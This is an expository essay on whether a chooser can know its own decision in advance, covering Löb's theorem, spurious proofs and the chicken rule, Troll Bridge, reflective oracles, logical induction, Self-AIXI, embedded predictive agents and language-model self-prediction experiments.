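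Since `agent` is deterministic, "agent takes both boxes" is logically false, like "the hundredth prime is even", and a long enough calculation would refute it. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, call such suppositions counterpossibles, or logically impossible counterfactuals. Slepnev's program has to reason about what would follow from one, and knowing its own decision in advance can harm that reasoning.

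### Why a refuted action can look worthless

In logic, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. It is therefore true whenever P is false, so anyone who can prove that P is false can also prove "if P, then Q" for any Q, including a false one.

Suppose a program must take one of two envelopes, one with 5 dollars in it and one with 10, and keeps the money inside. Early in its search it proves "I will not take 10". It can then prove "if I take 10, I get 0". It can also prove "if I take 10, I get 10" from the rules. Both conditionals are true, but if the program happens to compare the first one with "if I take 5, I get 5", it will take 5. Its early conclusion that it would not take 10 is then correct.

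This is the five-and-ten problem, which Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, treat as the simplest case of a chooser that knows too much about itself. (A program that used probabilities would have to divide by zero to calculate what to expect from an action it was certain not to take.) They point out that people don't have this problem. If someone who knows she will take the 10 dollars is asked what would happen if she took the 5, she may think of something absurd, such as that she would have to be blind. This does no harm because it only makes the worse option look bad, whereas the program's absurd belief is about the better option.

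So knowing its choice in advance is dangerous for a program that treats "if I take 10" as a logical conditional, but the problem doesn't show that such knowledge is impossible.

### Löb's theorem

A program can prove that it won't take 10 even though it is looking for the larger payoff. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 explains how. It applies to formal systems that can prove statements about their own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers.

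Suppose a system can prove that if a statement P is provable, then P is true (□P → P, where □P stands for "P is provable"). According to Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P itself. This is surprising because anyone who trusts the system should accept □P → P for every statement P, but the system can prove it only for statements that it can prove anyway.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself, which logicians can construct much as programmers write a program that contains its own text. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "if L is provable, then P", and suppose the system proves □P → P.

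1. Assume that L is provable. The system then proves "if L is provable, then P", because this is equivalent to L.
2. The system can check the proof of L, so it also proves "L is provable".
3. From these two results it proves P. So P is provable, and therefore, by □P → P, P is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if L is provable, then P. The system can go through this reasoning itself, so it proves "if L is provable, then P", and hence L.
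5. Since L is now provable without any assumption, the system also proves "L is provable". Together with step 4, this gives P.

If P is "0 = 1", then □P → P means that the system is consistent, so Gödel's result about consistency is a special case of the theorem.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same difficulty in the standard logics of knowledge and belief, on which most models of rational agents rely. A logic of knowledge, for example, has the axiom that whatever one knows is true. If the reasoner can also form sentences like L, the logic becomes inconsistent. The paper proposes two replacement logics that avoid this.

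### A program that takes the smaller amount

Here is a simplified version of the program that Demski and Garrabrant discuss:

```
choose():
    search all proofs up to a fixed length for a proof of
        "if I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0"
    if the search finds one, take 5
    otherwise, take 10
```

The program looks safe because it takes 10 unless it finds a proof that doing so pays nothing. Let P be the statement in quotation marks, and suppose P has a proof short enough for the search to find. The program then takes 5 and gets 5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take 10, so the second half has a false premise and is also true. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.

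This argument relies only on the text of the program and the rules of the game, so the formal system can prove its conclusion. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P. The program finds the proof and takes 5. (Löb's theorem itself puts no limit on the length of proofs, but a version of it holds for searches with a generous enough limit.)

Demski and Garrabrant call a proof like this spurious, though every step in it is valid. The program can't correct itself by running for longer, because "if I take 10, I get 0" is true of a program that takes 5.

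They admit they cheated slightly, because only a proof in favour of 5 affects this program's choice. A fairer program would look for any proof about the payoffs of both actions and take the better one. Its choice would depend on which proof it found first. If it tried short proofs first, it would take 10, because it is easy to prove that each envelope pays what it contains. But spurious proofs can be short too. If the game ran a long calculation before paying out the 10 dollars, a proof that taking 10 pays 10 would have to work through that calculation. The spurious proof could skip it, since a program that takes 5 never reaches the calculation.

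Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) describes another version, in which an adviser supplies the proof. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which these programs were meant to make precise.) If the adviser gives a valid proof that an action is best, the program takes that action. Otherwise it decides for itself. The adviser looks only for a proof that taking 5 is best. If such a proof exists, the adviser will find it and the program will take 5, which makes the conclusion true. It follows by Löb's theorem that such a proof exists. The program resembles a compliant Ada, whose friend can make either of two predictions come true by announcing it, except that here the adviser can also give a valid proof of the bad prediction.

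### The chicken rule

Slepnev's 2010 program avoids this problem because it acts on the largest payoff it can prove. If it proved early on that it wouldn't take 10, it could also prove "if I take 10, I get a trillion". It would then take 10, so the conclusion of the early proof would be false. A system that proves only truths therefore can't produce such a proof, at least if the length limit leaves room for the extra step.

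Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows that the order of the search can determine what a program chooses. He considers programs that accept the first payoff they can prove for each action and that know the order in which they check the possibilities. Suppose such a program starts by checking whether taking 10 pays 0. If it were provable that the program won't take 10, it would find a proof that taking 10 pays 0, and would take the 5 dollars in the other envelope instead. So if it is provable that the program won't take 10, then it won't. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable that the program won't take 10, and the program takes 5. A program that checks the highest possible payoff first avoids this problem. Benson-Tilsen proves that no other order guarantees the best choice in every game of this kind.

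Vladimir Nesov had already turned the idea into an explicit rule in 2011. In a comment on Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), he gives it as "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". It is usually called the chicken rule, because the program plays chicken with the universe by threatening to do anything that it can prove it won't do:

```
choose():
    for each action A:
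        search all proofs up to length N for a proof of "I will not do A"
        if the search finds one, do A immediately
    for each action A:
        find a proof of "if I do A, I get U", for some payoff U
    do the action with the largest U
```

If the program's formal system is consistent, the search never finds a proof of "I will not do A", so the program never has to do A in response. Suppose the search did find one. The program would then do A. Its run up to that point would be a finite calculation that the system could check line by line, so the system would also prove "I will do A", contradicting the first proof. The system also contains no proof of "I will take 10" that is more than a few lines shorter than the search limit, because a few more lines would turn it into a proof of "I will not take 5" that the search would find.

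We still need to rule out spurious conditionals. Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, explains how to do this by choosing a large enough N. Suppose the honest proof of "if I take 10, I get 10" has 1,000 lines, and a spurious proof of "if I take 10, I get 0" has at most 1,000. The program can't get both 10 and 0, so the two proofs together show that it won't take 10. The combined proof has at most slightly more than 2,000 lines. If N is 2,100, the chicken rule would find it, but we have just seen that a consistent system contains no such proof. So no spurious proof has 1,000 lines or fewer, and the program finds the honest one first if it tries shorter proofs before longer ones.

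A reader of Nesov's post objected that N is part of the program, so raising N might make the honest proofs longer too. This could happen in some games, but not in this one, because the honest proofs use only the rules of the game, not facts about how the program chooses.

Slepnev's 2011 program has no limit on proof length. It uses a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether programs stop, and so can determine whether *any* proof of a statement exists. Slepnev assumes that the proof system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, because consistency isn't enough for this program. If the oracle finds no proof of "I will not take 5" and the program moves on to its next action, the system may be unable to prove that no such proof exists, and so unable to prove what the program does next.

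### Ignorance by design

An onlooker can still find out what these programs will do. The program with a length limit eventually stops, so we can write out everything it does, including its unsuccessful search, as a very long calculation that ends with "take 10". This calculation is a proof in the program's own system, but it is far too long for the search to find. Nesov recognises that the rule can at most prevent the program from finding the proof before it decides.

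Slepnev's oracle program has no proof, of any length, of its action in its own system. But if that system is Peano arithmetic, an onlooker can prove what the program will do by using a stronger system, such as standard set theory, which can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound. *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) translates programs of this kind into formulas of provability logic, the logic of the symbol □. An ordinary computer can then work out which action such a program will take, even though the program needs an imaginary oracle.

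This looks like MacKay's split between the chooser and the onlookers, and is more rigorous than his example of a brain. Onlookers can prove that the program will take 10. If the program's search found a proof of this with a few lines to spare, the program would take 5 instead. But MacKay thought the split came from the way any brain stores its beliefs, whereas here it comes from code that a programmer added on purpose. Without that code, the program might prove what it was going to do, and then do it for a bad reason.

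MacKay also denied that his chooser was ignorant of anything, which is hard to believe of this program. It accepts the axioms and knows its own text, and together these imply that it will take 10. By MacKay's 1970 definition, the prediction has a claim to the program's unconditional assent, because the program has accepted everything from which the prediction follows. By his later test, it has no such claim, because the program would be wrong to believe the prediction if the search led it to do so. The two definitions seem to agree in his own examples, but they give different answers for a chooser that is committed to a conclusion it hasn't had time to reach.

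The rule also responds only to what the system can prove. Suppose a faster computer sends the program the message "you will take 10". If the program adds this to its axioms, it can prove that it won't take 5, so it takes 5 and the message is false. If it keeps the message in a file that the proof search never reads, it takes 10 and the message is correct. But it is unclear whether the program is then certain that it will take 10, just as it was unclear for the envelope program with a similar file.

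The rule also doesn't block evidence that isn't a proof. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that pictures a number only when it is just about to choose it. If a brain scan shows the agent picturing 5, anyone with access to the scan can show that it will choose 5. A chooser that saw its own scan might know this too, without proving anything from its source code. However, the agent forms the picture so late that doing so may already be part of the decision.

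Benson-Tilsen is uneasy about the rule because the program seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. He is also unsure whether a program that could edit its own code would keep the rule.

### When the system is wrong

The rule applies to every action, including terrible ones. Suppose the program could also burn both envelopes. If it proved at the start that it won't burn them, the rule would make it burn them. With a consistent system, the search finds no such proof and the money is safe. But if someone adds the axiom "this program never burns the envelopes", perhaps as a safety measure, the program will find the proof straight away and burn them.

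The program can't rule out this kind of failure by proving that its system is consistent, since Gödel showed that no consistent system of this sort can prove its own consistency. Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019), which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, turns this limitation into an objection to the chicken rule. A program chooses whether to cross a bridge. Its payoff is 10 if it crosses safely, 0 if it stays where it is, and −10 if a troll blows up the bridge. The troll does this if the program crosses for a dumb reason, which in the simplest version means that the program crosses and Peano arithmetic, the system the program uses, is inconsistent.

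*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents a similar problem without the troll, for a program that takes the risky action only if it can prove that doing so pays 10. Applied to the bridge, the program can reason as follows:

1. Suppose I cross. Then I have found a proof that if I cross, I get 10.
2. The system can check that I found this proof, so it can also prove that I cross, and hence that I get 10.
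3. I get 10 for crossing only if the system is consistent, so the system has proved its own consistency.
4. Only an inconsistent system can do that, so the system is inconsistent and the troll blows up the bridge.

The program has now proved "if I cross, the bridge blows up", so it doesn't cross. Demski uses Löb's theorem to reach the same result for a program that compares all the payoffs it can prove. Like Slepnev's first program, that program acts on the largest payoff it finds, which prevents it from proving that it won't cross, so it doesn't need a separate chicken rule. But it can still prove a bad conditional about crossing, because it could cross only if its proof system were broken.

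A reader replied to Demski that the reasoning seems sane when put in ordinary words: if I crossed, I would have proved that I'm consistent, so I would be inconsistent, so I had better not cross. Demski agrees that the reasoning isn't obviously pathological, but he doubts that it is sane. A chess player considering a move has to work out what would happen next on the board. If she assumes that only an insane player would make the move, and that such a player would also play the rest of the game badly, she may reject a good move just because she wasn't going to make it.

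They may both be right, because the conditional can be used to answer two different questions. Someone who learned that the program had crossed should conclude that its system was inconsistent, so the conditional is sound as a prediction. But it is a poor guide to what crossing would cause, since nothing the program does can make arithmetic inconsistent. Demski observes that these programs treat their own actions as if they were observations. In Anscombe's terms, the program chooses its action using the detective's list, which records what someone does, instead of the shopper's list, which guides what they do.

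Staying put is excusable for a program that acts only on proofs, because it can't prove that the bridge is safe. Demski also describes a chooser that weighs probabilities, and its mistake is harder to excuse. Its version of the chicken rule is to take any action it is certain it won't take, and the troll blows up the bridge only if the chooser crosses because of this rule. By a similar argument, the chooser becomes certain that crossing would end in an explosion. It stays put even if it would lose only a millionth of a point in the explosion and gain 10 points by crossing safely. Even a chooser that learns from experience could cross safely many times, then discover the proof and never cross again.

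Demski calls the result a catch-22, because these choosers need some version of the chicken rule to avoid spurious proofs, but the rule exposes them to Troll Bridge. He considers replacing the rule with a full account of what would happen if a program did something it doesn't do, but nobody has one. He also considers that Troll Bridge may be too hard, and that we have to accept that agents will be vulnerable to it. This is harder to accept because the danger isn't limited to trolls. The program must judge an action by assuming that it takes it, and the rule lets it do this only by assuming that its own reasoning has failed.

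Some recent work relies less on proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when agents will keep their own properties over time, which bears on Benson-Tilsen's doubt about whether a program would keep the chicken rule. Earlier research on this question studied agents that had to prove their actions met some standard, and Löb's theorem created serious obstacles for it. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that agents who reason with probabilities don't face the same obstacles, and Demski and colleagues sketch some basic results for agents that maximise expected utility.

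## Programs designed to predict their own actions

The chicken rule keeps a program from learning its next action too early. Other researchers have designed agents that instead model their own next action at every step and still choose it. These agents may be counterexamples to the claim that no chooser can be certain of a decision before making it, depending on what they predict, when, and how certain they become.

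### An oracle that sometimes answers at random

In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) supposes that both players are deterministic programs that know each other's code and predict each other perfectly. If the player who wants a match is going to play heads, the other will play tails. But the first player can predict that, so it will play tails instead. No pair of choices is consistent with both predictions. The programs also can't make their predictions by running each other's code, because then neither would ever finish.

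Their solution is to give both programs access to an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A program can query it about whether a machine M returns 1 with a probability greater than p, even if M consults the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, and may choose between them at random.

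This freedom in borderline cases is enough to deal with a machine that asks about itself and does the opposite:

```
M():
    ask the oracle whether M returns 1 with probability above 1/2
    if it says yes, return 0
    if it says no, return 1
```

Suppose M returned 1 with a probability above one half. The oracle would have to say yes, so M would always return 0, a contradiction. If the probability were below one half, the oracle would have to say no, so M would always return 1, which is also a contradiction. The probability must therefore be exactly one half. The oracle may then answer at random, and it has to say yes exactly half the time, because M returns 1 only when the oracle says no. If we change the threshold in M's question to 0.9, the same reasoning shows that M returns 1 with probability 0.9. The oracle's answers therefore help determine the probability that M returns 1, rather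 than reporting a probability M would have had anyway.

A contrary Ada had no stable prediction because of a jump, and the oracle's random answers fill in jumps of that kind. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that some oracle meets these conditions for every such question at once. But M never gets a forecast of what it will do on this occasion, and at best it could know that both actions are equally likely.

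An agent can also use the oracle to choose well. In one of their examples, action 0 pays 20 dollars and action 1 pays 15, which scale to payoffs of 1 and 0.75. The agent describes a machine E that returns 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. This probability would be above one half only if action 1 were better. The agent asks the oracle whether it is above one half, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. Here the answer is no, so the agent takes action 0 and gets 20 dollars. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that when several such agents play a game, they play a Nash equilibrium, in which none could do better by changing only its own strategy. In matching pennies, each plays heads half the time.

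This agent asks only about payoffs, but a programmer could add an opening line that asks whether the whole program, including this line, takes action 1 with a probability above one in a million, and then ignores the answer. The probability is zero, so the oracle must answer no, and the agent is all but certain of its action before it asks the question that decides it. To become completely certain, it could ask whether the probability is above zero, but that is a borderline case, so the oracle may answer yes or no. If it answers no, the agent can be certain, much like the envelope program when a faster computer sends it the word "left". If the two payoffs are equal, however, the deciding question is itself borderline. Separate calls to the oracle are independent even when they repeat a question, so a trial call wouldn't reveal how the deciding call will turn out.

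### Betting on one's own beliefs

Nobody can build a reflective oracle, so an ordinary program that is unsure what it will do needs another way to handle its uncertainty. Standard probability theory doesn't supply one. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) points out that if a calculation has a particular result, that result follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as it follows from anything. The laws of probability therefore require a perfect reasoner to be at least as sure of the result as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. By the same rule, a perfect reasoner that knew its own deterministic code and inputs would have to be certain of its choice from the start. The envelope program starts out uncertain even though it has both lists of cheques, because it still has to add them up.

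Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70 per cent. The prices change each day as a slow process produces proofs. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and a limited tolerance for losses could make unlimited profits by trading at these prices. Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm that meets this condition.

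The sentences can also be about the reasoner's own future prices. Consider "On day 100, the price of this sentence will be below 50 cents". If the price on day 100 were 70 cents, the sentence would be false, and a trader who foresaw this would sell. If it were 30 cents, the sentence would be true, and the trader would buy. Over a long series of such sentences, one for each day, this trading pushes the price ever closer to 50 cents. The reasoner can know roughly what it will believe, but not precisely enough to tell whether the price will be above or below 50 cents. For ordinary sentences, Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor learns to have accurate beliefs about its current beliefs, and to trust its future beliefs more than its current ones. Roughly, if it expects to give a theorem 80 per cent next week, it should give it about 80 per cent now, since otherwise a trader could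 profit by buying today and selling next week.

A chooser could use such a market to forecast its own choices. If its choices follow an easily described pattern, the market will learn the pattern and put a high price on "the next choice will be left" before anyone has added up the cheques. But the theorems guarantee only that the price gets close to a dollar in the long run. A price close to a dollar represents high confidence, which the claim about choosers allows.

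The theory doesn't forbid certainty either. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of a sentence never settles at zero or one dollar if the sentence can be neither proved nor refuted. Running a program will always prove or refute a sentence about what it will return by noon, so this result doesn't apply to such sentences. They also show that a logical inductor would still be one if all its prices were set to zero on the 23rd day, because the definition concerns only the long run. A logical inductor might therefore be certain of its choice one morning, rightly or wrongly. The theory leaves open how that certainty would affect the choice, because logical induction isn't a method of making decisions.

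### An agent that learns what it tends to do

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a method of making decisions that no computer could carry out. It considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and plans the course of action with the highest expected reward. It plans its own decisions instead of predicting them. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) illustrates the drawback with a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. A robot that only planned would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly, whereas one that predicted its own actions could learn to stay out.

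Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, designed a version called Self-AIXI that replaces planning with self-prediction. Besides its beliefs about the environment, it has beliefs about which policy it is following, a policy being a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of events. It treats its past actions as data about this, much as Ada's friend does with hers. The resulting forecast of its actions is its self-model. At each step it takes the action *a* with the highest value of

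Q(h, a),

where h is the history so far, and Q(h, a) is the total reward it expects if it does *a* now and afterwards acts as the self-model predicts. (Later rewards count for less.)

In this rule, the self-model mainly forecasts *later* choices, as Professor Procrastinate did. Wyeth gives the example of an agent that wants to get from one island to another. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying put is worth 5 points, swimming across 10, and drowning 0. If the self-model gives a 40 per cent chance that the agent will swim once it has jumped, jumping is worth 4 points and the agent stays put. At 60 per cent, jumping is worth 6 and the agent jumps.

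The self-model also gives a probability for the action the agent is about to take. The rule doesn't need this probability, so the self-model can even be certain about the action. For example, if the self-model includes only the best policy, it gives the right action a probability of one. The agent still uses the rule to compare all the actions, and picks the same one.

Of these designs, this one comes closest to a counterexample. But it depends on the formula that Catt and colleagues printed, in which the agent doesn't revise its view of itself when it supposes that it takes a particular action. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) argues that they probably intended a formula in which the agent does revise. The agent would then have to work out which policy it was following when it took an action that its only policy never takes,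 and that question has no answer. So the certainty is harmless only if the agent keeps it out of the calculation, like the envelope program, which has a file that it never uses in its addition. The forecast also doesn't clearly come *before* the choice, because the theory gives the agent unlimited computing power and treats each step as a single instant, in which both follow from the same history.

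The main theorem is that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI. In every environment that the agent considers possible, the expected gap between the value of its own behaviour and the value of the best behaviour shrinks to zero, with both values calculated from its beliefs about the environment. The proof uses the fact that the action the rule picks is at least as good as what the self-model would do on average. The self-model then learns from this action, so the next choice is based on a better forecast. Once the self-model predicts the agent accurately, no single change of action can bring much improvement.

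One of the theorem's two demanding assumptions about the agent is that the policies its self-model considers include the one it actually follows. This is called having a grain of truth, and it is hard to arrange because the agent's policy depends on its self-model. Catt and colleagues left the search for suitable classes of policies to later work. The 2025 paper on grains of truth showed that the policies a program can carry out with a reflective oracle form such a class. They include Self-AIXI's own policy, provided Self-AIXI may break ties at random.

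The agent must also be "sensible off-policy", a technical condition on what it expects after actions it doesn't normally take. Catt and colleagues conjecture that this condition holds except in exotic cases. Wyeth objects that the condition nearly assumes the conclusion. The agent on the island needs to know that it would swim, but it has never jumped, so it has no record of swimming to learn from.

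Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, remove this condition by making the agent occasionally act at random. They prove that its performance then comes arbitrarily close to the best possible, if the rate of random actions is low enough. The guarantee compares the agent with the best it could do from its present position, so an agent can meet it even after an irreversible mistake. The result still requires a grain of truth, as does their own new agent, which has no model of the world and directly predicts how much reward each action will bring.

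The random actions also limit what the agent can know about itself. If it acts at random 2 per cent of the time and has two options, it takes its favourite 98 + 1 = 99 per cent of the time, so a perfectly accurate self-model would assign that action a probability of 99 per cent. The agent could still be certain which option will be its favourite, which is arguably the part it decides.

### An agent inside its own model of the world

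Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines the two. Its agent considers whole "universes", each of which specifies both what the agent will do and what will happen to it, so the agent's own actions are evidence about everything else. This matters most if the world contains other agents like it. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The embedded agent can count its own cooperation as evidence that its copy will cooperate too. If it were already certain that it would cooperate, doing so would give it no new evidence about the copy.

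Meulemans and colleagues describe agents with different decision rules. One plans its entire future and ignores its self-model when it chooses. Another looks one step ahead, as Self-AIXI does. It picks the action with the highest expected reward if it then behaves as its self-model predicts. But it also takes into account what each action would reveal about which universe it is in. If every universe it considers possible is deterministic, taking an action rules out all the universes in which it does something else. The agent therefore picks the action for which the remaining universes give the most reward on average. Meulemans and colleagues say the agent acts as if its actions decide which universe it is in, though that was fixed all along.

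To make this comparison for every action, the agent must not be certain which one it will take. It calculates what to expect after an action as a conditional probability, which would mean dividing by zero if it were certain not to take that action, as in the five-and-ten problem. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning the agent never gives any possible action a probability of zero. An easy way to guarantee this is to include one universe in which everything happens at random. If that universe has a weight of one in a thousand and there are two actions, each action has a probability of at least one in two thousand.

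Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the agent gives some weight to the true universe, including the agent itself, its predictions almost surely approach the true probabilities, both for what will happen and what it will do. For an agent that never chooses at random, the self-model's probability for the action it is about to take therefore approaches one. It may pass 99 per cent and then 99.9, but the grain of uncertainty keeps it below 100. The assumption is again hard to satisfy, because the agent's list of universes has to include one that contains an agent with that same list. Meulemans and colleagues show how to construct such lists, using either reflective oracles or a predictor of their own design.

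This agent has an excellent but uncertain forecast of its choice, and it still chooses. That refutes the stronger view of some decision theorists that a chooser can't assign any probabilities to its own options. It gives only limited support to the claim that a chooser can't be certain of its choice beforehand, because this agent needs some doubt for a rule that uses conditional probabilities. An agent that compared its options in another way might not need it.

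A tiny doubt may not be enough for the rule to work well. According to Wyeth, a similar agent that read its own source code would presumably become certain of its future decisions. It wouldn't have to divide by zero, because it never gives any finite history a probability of exactly zero. But Wyeth thinks it worth investigating what happens when an action's probability gets very close to zero. Suppose the random universe is the only one left on the agent's list in which it takes the right-hand envelope. When the agent considers taking that envelope, it must assume it lives in the random universe, where the contents are random too. It will then misjudge the envelope however well it knows what is inside, which is a milder form of the five-and-ten problem.

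### Language models that forecast their answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested self-prediction in language models, the programs behind chatbots. The researchers trained models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as whether they would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They then trained a different model on records of the first model's behaviour and asked it the same questions. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, and its predictions stayed accurate after the researchers deliberately changed its behaviour. This worked only on simple tasks. Each prediction was also about a separate run, in which the researchers gave the model the prompt and checked its answer. The model isn't choosing that answer while it makes the prediction, just as Ada isn't choosing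 a job when she says which of two imaginary offers she would accept.

A better forecast does not always show that a model has special access to itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that a model may predict its own outputs better than another model can because the two were trained differently, without any introspection. It therefore tested whether a model's statements about language matched its own internal probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model, and found no such advantage across 21 models. Several more recent papers, cited in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), test whether models can notice noise or other disturbances in their internal activity, which concerns a model's present state rather than a choice it has yet to make.

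A closer parallel to Ada at ten o'clock would be a model that is about to write out its reasoning and then answer. An experimenter can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read the answer from the model's internal activity before the first word of reasoning appears. If the probe is right, the answer was predictable, but it may still have been undecided. To find out, the experimenter can alter the reasoning halfway through. If the answer stays the same however the reasoning is altered, the model had probably settled on it at the start. If a changed step leads to a different answer, the answer still depended partly on the reasoning, and the probe had predicted how that reasoning would turn out. In either case, the experimenter has the forecast, as Ada's friend does. To test whether the *model* can have foreknowledge, the experimenter would have to give it the probe's result, have it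 treat the answer as settled, and see whether its reasoning could still change the answer.
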